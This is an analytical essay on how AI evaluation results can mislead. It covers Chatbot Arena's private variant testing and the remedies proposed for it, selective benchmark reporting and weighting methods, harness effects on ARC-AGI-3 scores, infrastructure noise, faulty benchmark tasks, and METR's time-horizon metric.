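Choosing the luckiest of 27 equally good models would have added about 10 points to Meta's score. In the experiment with identical models, four other models ranked between two copies that scored 17 points apart, so 10 points might be worth a few places. That could hardly explain the drop from second to 32nd when Arena tested the downloadable version. The drop must mostly reflect a real difference between the two models, which no number of extra votes on the experimental one would have revealed.

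A released model can also have a real advantage that matters little outside Arena. This is a question of construct validity, because votes measure what Arena's visitors like in an answer, which may differ from what other users need. A company that picks the winner of 27 private tests selects for what those visitors like.

Singh and colleagues looked for this by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model that differed only in how much of their fine-tuning data came from Arena. They then had GPT-4o judge each version's answers against Llama-3.1-8B's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

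| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on the exam questions in MMLU fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a model as judge, so the result can't show with certainty how people would vote. This objection is fair because a model trained on Arena data could do better with the model judge than with human voters. ArenaHard's ranking correlates closely with Arena's (98.6%), but that correlation was measured across existing models.

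MMLU is also a weak test of whether the improvement carries over, since a model could become much better at conversation without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly. Training on Arena data probably helps with Arena-like prompts, but the experiment doesn't show how useful it would be to people who ask for other things.

Recent data is especially helpful because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Companies with many variants on the site collect more prompts. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

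### Who got tested most

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in about 34% of the contests they sampled, while Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. These are the highest daily values from samples of 100 to 200 contests, so they too have a selection bias, but not enough to explain a tenfold difference.

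Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%, compared with the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of the difference is because the 8.8% covers only models that the researchers classed as fully open-source. The later version of the paper gives 38.6% when open-weight models are included.

The paper also criticises the way Arena retired models. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in contests by spring 2025, but Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can affect the scores if voters' interests change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while gradually switching the voters from one kind of task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because that model's score was still based mostly on the old task. They chose models with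 extreme strengths and weaknesses (one beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it was on Arena.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear unusually rarely. Arena countered that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as labs such as OpenAI or xAI. That comparison leaves out Meta and Google, which tested the most by the researchers' count. Arena sells evaluations to businesses, including the labs whose models it ranks. Anyone can repeat the best-of-N calculation without having to trust either side.

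### Proposed remedies and Arena's current rules

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. Arena has clearly adopted one and partly adopted another, according to the current policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Proposal | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score permanently | Not adopted: Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer may withdraw a variant |
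| Cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time | Not adopted: developers may test several, limited only by the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted: Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or both dearer and worse than others |
| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Partly: public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
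| List all retired models | Adopted: Arena keeps a public list |

The rules on variants are the same as in the 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Arena has been stricter about entries that differ from the released model. If a developer wants a score listed before release, it must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical and release the model within two weeks. Arena removes the entry if the models turn out to differ. This rule addresses the problem with Llama 4 more directly than a cap on variants would have.

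Before releasing a model, a developer can still run as many private tests as Arena has room for and release only the highest-scoring variant. Once a model is public, the developer can no longer stop a test that has begun, and Arena will publish the score.

To deal with luck, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label in September 2025 for any model tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has received enough new votes. In their reply to the paper, the organisers had planned to use such a label only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The rule they adopted covers more models but does not specify how many votes are enough.

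Arena may now treat a score as stable after as few as 1,000 votes. If the error is 5 points after 3,000 votes, it is about 8.7 after 1,000, and the best of 50 equally good models would gain nearly 20 points by luck. Readers can see from a label that the score may change, but not that it is more likely to fall than to rise.

Arena could remove this bias by scoring each released model only on votes cast after its release. It has done something similar at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. A cap of three variants would remove less of the bias, leaving an expected gain from luck of about 4 points in the example with an error of 5, but it would also limit how much data one company could collect.

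Publishing every private score would let readers see both the luck and the real differences between variants. It might also drive developers to test elsewhere, since they may not want competitors to see their failures. Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to test models anonymously before release. They also suggest that developers disclose how many variants they tested, which the current policy does not require. Disclosing the number would reveal much less about unreleased products than publishing every score, and readers could use it to estimate how far luck might have raised the published score.

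Outsiders may also find the rankings harder to check than they once expected. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules from 2025, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, so that others could reproduce it. The current policy mentions only "a fraction of the data".

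## Which benchmarks a developer reports and how they are averaged

On Chatbot Arena, a company could choose which variant of a model to publish. In its own release report it can choose which benchmarks to publish, and anyone who wants an overall ranking must then decide how much each benchmark counts. Suppose three models get these invented scores on four tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Long documents | Average of all four | Average without coding | Average with long documents counted twice |
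|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 60 | 74 | 58 | 71.0 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| B | 74 | 82 | 72 | 60 | 72.0 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| C | 70 | 68 | 68 | 78 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 72.4 |

The choice of benchmarks and how they are weighted can change which model ranks first, even when every score is accurate. For example, if three models take four tests, model B might have the highest average across all four, model A might have the highest if coding is left out, and model C might have the highest if the long-document test counts double.

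If test i has weight w_i, model A's lead over model B is the sum of w_i(A_i − B_i) over all the tests, where A_i and B_i are the models' scores on test i. A leads under any positive weights if it scores higher on every test, but if B scores higher on even one, giving that test enough weight will put B ahead. Equal weights are also a choice, and they do not give tests equal influence. If models' scores span 40 points on one test and 4 on another, the first will largely decide the ranking.

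### Six winners from one set of results

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed that the choice of tasks can change which model ranks first. They averaged the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language understanding tasks, over every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed about the top three. On another collection, which tests models on long sequences, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks listed.

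Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one architecture, so their scores were probably close, as scores at the top of a leaderboard usually are. Noise may explain some of the changes in which model ranked first.

Dehghani and colleagues worried mainly about choices made by whole research communities. Reviewers expected papers on language models to report GLUE, and seven of its eight tasks involved matching two or more pieces of text, which suited some architectures better than others. In fields without an agreed set of tests, such as recommender systems, researchers could instead pick tests that suited their method. Developers of language models now have many tests to choose from. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) counted 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a test for such models between January 2022 and August 2026.

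### The gaps in what developers publish

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model entries on 148 benchmarks. The same model at different settings counts as a separate entry. The scores cover only 10.3% of the possible pairs of entry and benchmark, or about 15 benchmarks per entry. The share would be lower with the benchmarks that Lin and Lin left out because they had fewer than 15 scores.

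A cell in a results table can be empty because the developer ran the test, got a bad result and left it out. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *GardenBench*, criticise release reports for allowing this. They add that developers sometimes build their own tests, as Anthropic did with a biology benchmark it used to evaluate Claude Fable 5.

Many gaps have a more innocent explanation. The test may not have existed when the model came out, may have cost too much to run, or may not have suited the model's purpose. A developer of a small translation model has little reason to report a test of software agents. Some tests have also become too easy. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two tests on which the strongest models now do so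 well that the results hardly separate them.

The reason a developer omits some benchmarks matters to anyone who averages the remaining scores. Suppose a model's results vary around its general level with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the developer publishes only the better half. If the results are normally distributed, the published average will be about 4 points too high. Rerunning the published tests would not reveal this, because the model does perform that well on them.

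### How Lin and Lin combine the scores

Averaging raw scores from such a table would mostly reward developers for reporting easy tests. Lin and Lin therefore give each benchmark a curve that relates a model's ability to its expected score:

expected score = Φ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If an easy test has b = 0 and a hard one has b = 2, both with a = 2, a model of ability 1 should score about 98% on the easy test and 2% on the hard one. Both scores imply the same ability. If the model's ability rose to 1.5, it would gain about 2 percentage points on the easy test and 14 on the hard one.

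Nobody knows the abilities or the curves beforehand, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Start with a rough ability for each model, based on its average percentile on the benchmarks it has scores for.
2. Fit each benchmark's curve to the scores, treating the abilities as known.
3. Find the ability for each model that best fits its scores, treating the curves as known. Scores far from their curve count for less.
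4. Put the abilities back on a standard scale and repeat from step 2, stopping after six rounds.

The third step also needs a weight for each benchmark. With equal weights, a benchmark that appears in five slightly different versions counts five times. To prevent this, Lin and Lin use a language model to turn a short description of each benchmark into a vector, and measure the angle d between each pair of vectors. They then calculate how crowded each benchmark's neighbourhood is:

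density of benchmark i = sum over all benchmarks j of exp(−d_ij² / 2h²)

Each benchmark's weight is one divided by its density. A benchmark with no close neighbours has a density of 1, because it counts itself, and keeps its full weight. Five identical listings each have a density of 5, so each gets a fifth of the weight and together they count as one benchmark. The constant h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as neighbours.

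These weights depend on written descriptions of the tests, and two tests with different descriptions could still measure the same ability. After controlling for general ability, Lin and Lin found no clear link on BIG-bench between how similar two tasks' descriptions were and how similarly models performed on them.

### A full pool against a curated ten

Lin and Lin tested whether using more benchmarks produces a better ranking of models. They hid whole families of related tests, ranked the models on the rest, and measured how well this ranking matched the models' order on the hidden tests. They used rank correlation, where 1 means that two orders agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. Each comparison ranked the same models with a larger pool of benchmarks and a small pool of ten, taken from an older version of the Intelligence Index, a composite score published by the testing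 firm Artificial Analysis.

| Method | Ten benchmarks, models with at least 3 of them | Full pool, same models | Ten benchmarks, models with at least 1 of them | Full pool, same models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 0.819 | 0.827 | 0.742 | 0.765 |
| Curves with equal weights | 0.804 | 0.840 | 0.765 | 0.799 |
| Curves with density weights | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.765 | 0.802 |

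Using the full pool with density weights raised the correlation by 0.035 in the first group of models (95% interval 0.018 to 0.052) and by 0.036 in the second. Equal weights did about as well, so this modest gain did not come from the density weights. Replacing the curves with straight lines gave slightly higher correlations on the full pool, at 0.849 and 0.815.

Much of the trouble may come from how developers run the tests. Lin and Lin identified 38 benchmarks that developers might have run with different versions or settings. Without these, the gain from the full pool fell to 0.024 and was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the same models and hidden tests, removing them raised the curated suite's correlation from 0.743 to 0.791. Adding all the other benchmarks, including the inconsistent ones, had raised it to 0.794. A few comparable tests therefore predicted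 almost as well as a large mixed pool, although the removal also changed which subjects the suite covered.

Lin and Lin disclose that they designed this comparison after seeing earlier results. They then planned a second one in advance, on BIG-bench results for 30 older models that they had not used before. Going from ten tasks to the full set raised the correlation from 0.166 to 0.249.

### Listing the same benchmark five times

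In another experiment, Lin and Lin added four exact copies of one benchmark and ranked all 354 entries again. They did this for each of eight benchmarks. Entries moved an average of 5.9 places when ranked by a plain average of standardised scores, 1.95 places when ranked using curves with equal weights, and 0.63 places with density weights, though one entry still moved 44 places.

Real developers would not all report the same versions of a test, so Lin and Lin also gave the copies to only some of the models that had the original score. The table shows the average number of places moved.

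| Share of models with the copies | Equal weights | Density weights | Density within each model's own benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

At 25%, density weights did worse than equal ones. Each of the five listings gets a fifth of the benchmark's weight, so for a model with only the original score, the benchmark loses four fifths of its influence. Missing scores like these are common in the real data. For 66 of the 148 benchmarks, at most a quarter of the models with a score also had one on the benchmark with the most similar description. Lin and Lin solved this by calculating the density separately for each model, counting only the benchmarks it has scores for. They developed this method after finding the problem, but it beat equal weights in all 88 scenarios.

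Exact copies are an artificial case, but the collection contains many closely related benchmarks. Of its 148 benchmarks, 79 belong to 24 families with several listings each. RULER, which tests models on long texts, appears six times, once for each text length. When Lin and Lin kept only one AIME listing, the affected models moved by an average of 10.8 places with equal weights and 8.7 with the revised ones. Some of that movement comes from discarding scores rather than from removing double counting.

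### Do models look stronger on the tests that laboratories report?

None of these experiments can show what developers left out, because the hidden test scores had also been published. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, looked for signs of gaming more directly. It fitted a similar set of S-shaped curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests and the rest from outside sources.

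Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading laboratories had publicly reported a score on it. If laboratories train for these benchmarks or report them selectively, models should seem more capable on them than on others. To keep the difficulty similar, Ho and colleagues used only benchmarks created since 2024. That left nine optimized-for benchmarks, and from the rest they took the ten with the most scores.

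Ability on such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so a separate fit to each group would give numbers that nobody could compare. Ho and colleagues therefore put one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups and fixed its difficulty and slope. They repeated the analysis with each benchmark as the anchor and averaged the results. (They count 20 anchors, although the two groups contain 19 benchmarks.)

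Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that laboratories report. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, but at their estimate of 0.55 units a year it is more than a fifth, or about two and a half months. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so there was no significant evidence of gaming.

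They don't report the test's power, but we can estimate it roughly. If the errors are normal and 0.22 is a two-sided p-value, the standard error is about 0.10 units, and the test had only a 23% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.12 units. For the usual 80% chance, the effect would have had to be about 0.27 units, or half a year's progress. Ho and colleagues place GPT-5 only 0.14 units above OpenAI's earlier o3, so the test could easily miss an effect as large as the gap between two leading models.

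The design has other limits. It measures an average over all models. If every laboratory gains equally from the tests it reports, the ranking does not change, but a single laboratory that gamed its reporting far more than the others would distort the ranking while barely moving the average. Ho and colleagues also avoided collecting results from systems built for one benchmark, which removed some of the most heavily optimised scores. When a model had results from several test settings, they kept the highest, which adds selection bias.

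### Developers' scores against independent reruns

Rerunning a developer's benchmark is a more direct check, but people rarely do it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported results on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

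That figure covers disagreements between any two organisations and ignores which score was higher, so it doesn't show that developers exaggerate. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a case that is consistent with exaggeration, in which Google reported 71.8% on MMLU for a Gemini model in 2023 and outside researchers got 65.2%. But honest evaluators can disagree by much more. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that the largest of the first Llama models scored 63.7% on MMLU in one harness and 48.8% in another.

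Readers need to know the settings to tell these explanations apart, but developers seldom report them. Reuel and colleagues looked for basic details such as temperature and prompt where a developer and an outsider had both published results. The outsiders had reported 16.6% of these details and the developers none. Some details may be missing because they never reached the databases the study used.

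Comparisons with rival models are often no better documented. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Developers copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports in 22 of them, and reran the rivals in one common setup in only eight. Only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation.

### How much of a ranking survives

There is fairly strong evidence that broad rankings are robust. Lin and Lin applied their method to Artificial Analysis's data, and across 603 model entries their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the firm's own index. The two rankings share many scores, so some agreement is inevitable, but they combine those scores in very different ways. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, their estimate of yearly progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. Almost any sensible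 selection of benchmarks is enough to tell whether this year's models are better than last year's.

Rankings are less reliable for models near each other. Both of Lin and Lin's rankings had Claude Fable 5.1 first, but Kimi K3 was 9th in one and 17th in the other, and a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash was 10th and 22nd. They also compared pairs of recent models that ranked within three places of each other in November 2026 data. An ordering based on eight benchmarks predicted which of the two would do better on a ninth only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

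The choice of benchmarks matters more when models are really better at some subjects than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their general ability predicted, and lower on one that involves locating images on a map. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A developer can exploit such differences by leading with the subject its model is good at, without hiding any failure.

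Lin and Lin also simulated selective reporting. They hid three quarters of the scores in the almost complete BIG-bench data and compared the new ranking of the 30 models with the original. When they hid scores at random, models moved by an average of 3.7 places. When they made a score one standard deviation above a task's average about seven times as likely to be kept as an average score, models moved by an average of 5.0 places, and the correlation with held-out tasks fell from 0.174 to 0.112. Selective reporting would therefore make rankings less reliable than missing data alone would. How selectively real developers report is unknown, because measuring it would require their unpublished scores.

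### Declared suites, independent indices and open weights

Developers could remove most of the suspicion of selective reporting by naming their benchmarks before testing the final model, then reporting every result or explaining why one is missing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) similarly recommends that developers state in advance which kinds of results on chemical and biological risks would suggest that a model is more dangerous than expected. However, developers can train for a declared suite, and models eventually score too high for it to distinguish between them. Its maintainers then have to replace tests, preferably running the old and new versions on the same models so that readers can see how much the change alone affects scores.

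When developers haven't declared which benchmarks they will report, readers can give more weight to those that several developers report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used this rule to select benchmarks for checking, keeping those that appeared in the release reports of at least two of five companies. The rule excludes benchmarks that only one company chose to report, but it can't identify any that all five avoided.

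The independent firm Artificial Analysis runs benchmarks itself, so a developer cannot keep a bad result out of the firm's index by declining to publish it. The firm still chooses the tests and their weights, and it has revised the index over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, fits its curves statistically, but its makers still choose the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

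How much coding should count compared with mathematics depends on what someone wants the model for, so no formula can determine it. Index makers can publish every score and let readers change the weights. They could also run a multiverse analysis over many reasonable weightings and report each model's range of ranks. In the invented example, all three models would range from first to last or close to it, which is more informative than B's one-point lead.

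Such an analysis needs comparable records, and Batzner and colleagues have built a public repository of them covering 22,235 models. Each record includes who ran the test and, where known, the settings. When two results conflict, the repository keeps both.

Letting readers set the weights in a benchmark average gives them a degree of freedom too. A company that already prefers one model can adjust the weights until that model wins. It can avoid this by basing the weights on its own workload before looking at the scores. If 70% of its use is coding, coding tests should get about 70% of the weight, provided they predict how well a model does the work its programmers do.

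## Agent tests: ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of test setup

People who weight benchmarks to match their own work still need to know how the testers ran each one. An agent's score can depend more on the test setup than on the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, in a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

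### What a harness does between steps

On a question test, the harness sends one prompt and reads one answer. On an agent test, the harness sends the model its instructions and the current state of the task, the model replies with an action, and the harness carries out the action and returns the result. This loop can repeat hundreds of times on a long task. Whoever builds the harness decides whether the model can run code or search files, what information the instructions include, whether the model may retry after a failure, and how many steps, hours or dollars it can use.

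The builder also controls the model's memory. The model keeps only what the harness sends back from earlier rounds, and it can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a task exceeds that limit, the harness can delete the oldest part (truncation) or have the model summarise it (compaction). Many models also write private reasoning before they act, and the harness can return that reasoning in later rounds or discard it.

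Small handicaps compound over a long task. If a task takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish without a mistake 61% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to 22%. Agents can often notice a mistake and recover, so the effect is usually smaller in practice.

### The games and their scoring

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions. It isn't given the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by acting and watching what changes.

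The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number that people needed when they first played it. An agent gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. People who got stuck on a level don't affect its baseline, so 100% is well above what a typical person achieves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

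When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best frontier model scored 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores in the standard harness then rose. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

These official scores come from "semi-private" games that ARC Prize does not publish. Anyone can play the public games. They seem to be easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them.

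Early results suggested that the harness mattered. In ARC Prize's technical report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game with the plain setup and 97.1% with a harness developed at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with both setups.

### What the adapted harness changed

OpenAI's researchers wondered why a model that could solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low scores to two features of the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes on them but not the thinking behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most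 about 42 screens, while some games run to hundreds.

OpenAI reran the public games through its own interface, which retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI turned on both settings together, so the two scores can't separate their effects.

ARC Prize replied that official scores used a standardised approach without provider-specific settings, as The Decoder reported. By September it was publishing both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs on the semi-private games for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting:

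| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard (rounded) | Cost, adapted (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

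In the standard harness, changing the effort level moved the score by 45 points, and low effort did worse than none. In the adapted harness, changing the effort level moved the score by about three points. A tester who used only the adapted harness would conclude that effort hardly matters on these games.

The adapted runs were also cheaper at every level. A model that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again before each move. The headline figure of 99.9% is the best of six results, but the worst was 96.7%, so choosing the best raised the score only slightly.

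### Which comparisons the scores allow

Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 requires each model's score in both the standard harness and an adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for Astra and for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard-harness score for Fable 5.2, which is 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, almost certainly its score in an adapted harness, because the list also shows the adapted scores for the other two models.

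| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Switching from the standard harness to the adapted one raised Astra's score from 70.3% to 100%. Fable scored 81.2% in the standard harness, about 11 points above Astra, but trailed Astra by about two points in the adapted one. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% cannot establish which model is better, because the harnesses differ as well as the models.

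Neither lead is very secure. There were 55 semi-private games when ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8. If an agent scored either 0 or 100 on each, the difference between two models with scores like these would have a standard error of about 8 points. The true error is probably smaller, since agents can get partial credit and both models play the same games, but an 11-point lead could still be partly due to chance. In the adapted harness, all three models are within three points of the maximum, so the games barely distinguish them.

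Comparisons over time have the same problem. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% from July and GPT-6's 99.95% from September in the same column, although the two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still remarkable for two months. The other 37 points came from changing the harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI relied on the higher score when it announced the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but did not claim that the model was AGI.

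### The case for each harness

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. If each company used its own harness, a high score might reflect the harness's memory system, perhaps one designed for these games, and nobody could tell how much of it was due to the model. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. When it let GPT-6 Astra write and run code in a more elaborate harness, the model built maze solvers and libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter.

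The case for the adapted harness is that it tests the model as people use it. OpenAI trained its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, and they do so in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Neither setting contains any knowledge of the games. The comparison with people also supports keeping the reasoning, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago.

The standard harness compares models when each has the same interface and must rely on its own notes. The adapted harness measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. A company choosing an agent needs results from the adapted harness, and so does a government judging what a model could do if misused, because users will have those features. The standard harness is more useful to a researcher who wants to compare models separately from the products around them.

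Scores from the standard harness still depend on the memory limit and instruction wording that ARC Prize chose. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported a score of 1.5%, also announced a new default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. The change was sensible, but scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable.

### How far elicitation can go

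Other developers have gone much further than retaining a model's reasoning. Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. Zeng and colleagues report 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Opus played first, Fable replayed any game that scored below 80, and the researchers kept the higher score. This rule can only raise the total, and it depends on knowing the official score, which an agent in ordinary use would not have. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, report 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%.

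Weaker models can gain as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's 2026 competition, which barred internet access and limited hardware. The entry used an open-weight model, compressed to fit on a single graphics card, and its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness, but the test conditions differed, so the scores don't show that the smaller model is better. Frieder attributes the result to many design, training and inference choices, not just the harness, and none of them was enough alone.

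Researchers have no natural point at which to stop improving a harness, so the amount of elicitation is a researcher degree of freedom. A developer that spends weeks on a harness for its own model but runs a rival's model with default settings has weakened the baseline, just as it would by tuning the temperature only for its own model.

### Computing resources and faulty tasks

A coding agent's score also depends on the computing resources it is given. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. These ranged from a strict limit at each task's recommended memory and processing power to no limit at all. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one (p < 0.01), and neighbouring models on a leaderboard often differ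 by less.

Crashes explain only part of this. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of attempts under the strictest limit to 0.5% with no limit. Up to about three times the recommended resources, loosening the limit mainly reduced crashes, and the score did not rise significantly. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries. A tight limit therefore favours agents that write efficient code, while a loose one favours those that use whatever is available. Both are reasonable to test, but the scores are not interchangeable.

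Some tasks are broken, so no agent could complete them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged 25.7% as having a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable as written. For example, one task's instructions tell the agent to inspect a project's history with a program that isn't installed, and another task's test accepts only one way of sorting some records, which the instructions don't specify. The share of tasks flagged was 14.1% for coding benchmarks, 20.6% for agent and tool-use benchmarks, and 42.2% for safety benchmarks.

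The auditor also makes mistakes, so the 25.7% is better read as an estimate than a count. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently corrected 21 problems in their tasks, and an audit with an earlier Claude model found 14 of them. Of the audit's 24 findings on those tasks, 14 closely matched a correction. The other 10 were not necessarily wrong, since the maintainers may have missed some faults.

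When the researchers removed the flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some models changed rank. Part of the rise could be circular if the auditor was run in the one of its two modes that shows it which tasks the agents failed. Even a careful audit leaves evaluators to choose which tasks to drop, and they should do so without looking at how the choice affects the ranking.

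### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The evaluation group METR summarises an agent's ability as a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can keep working.

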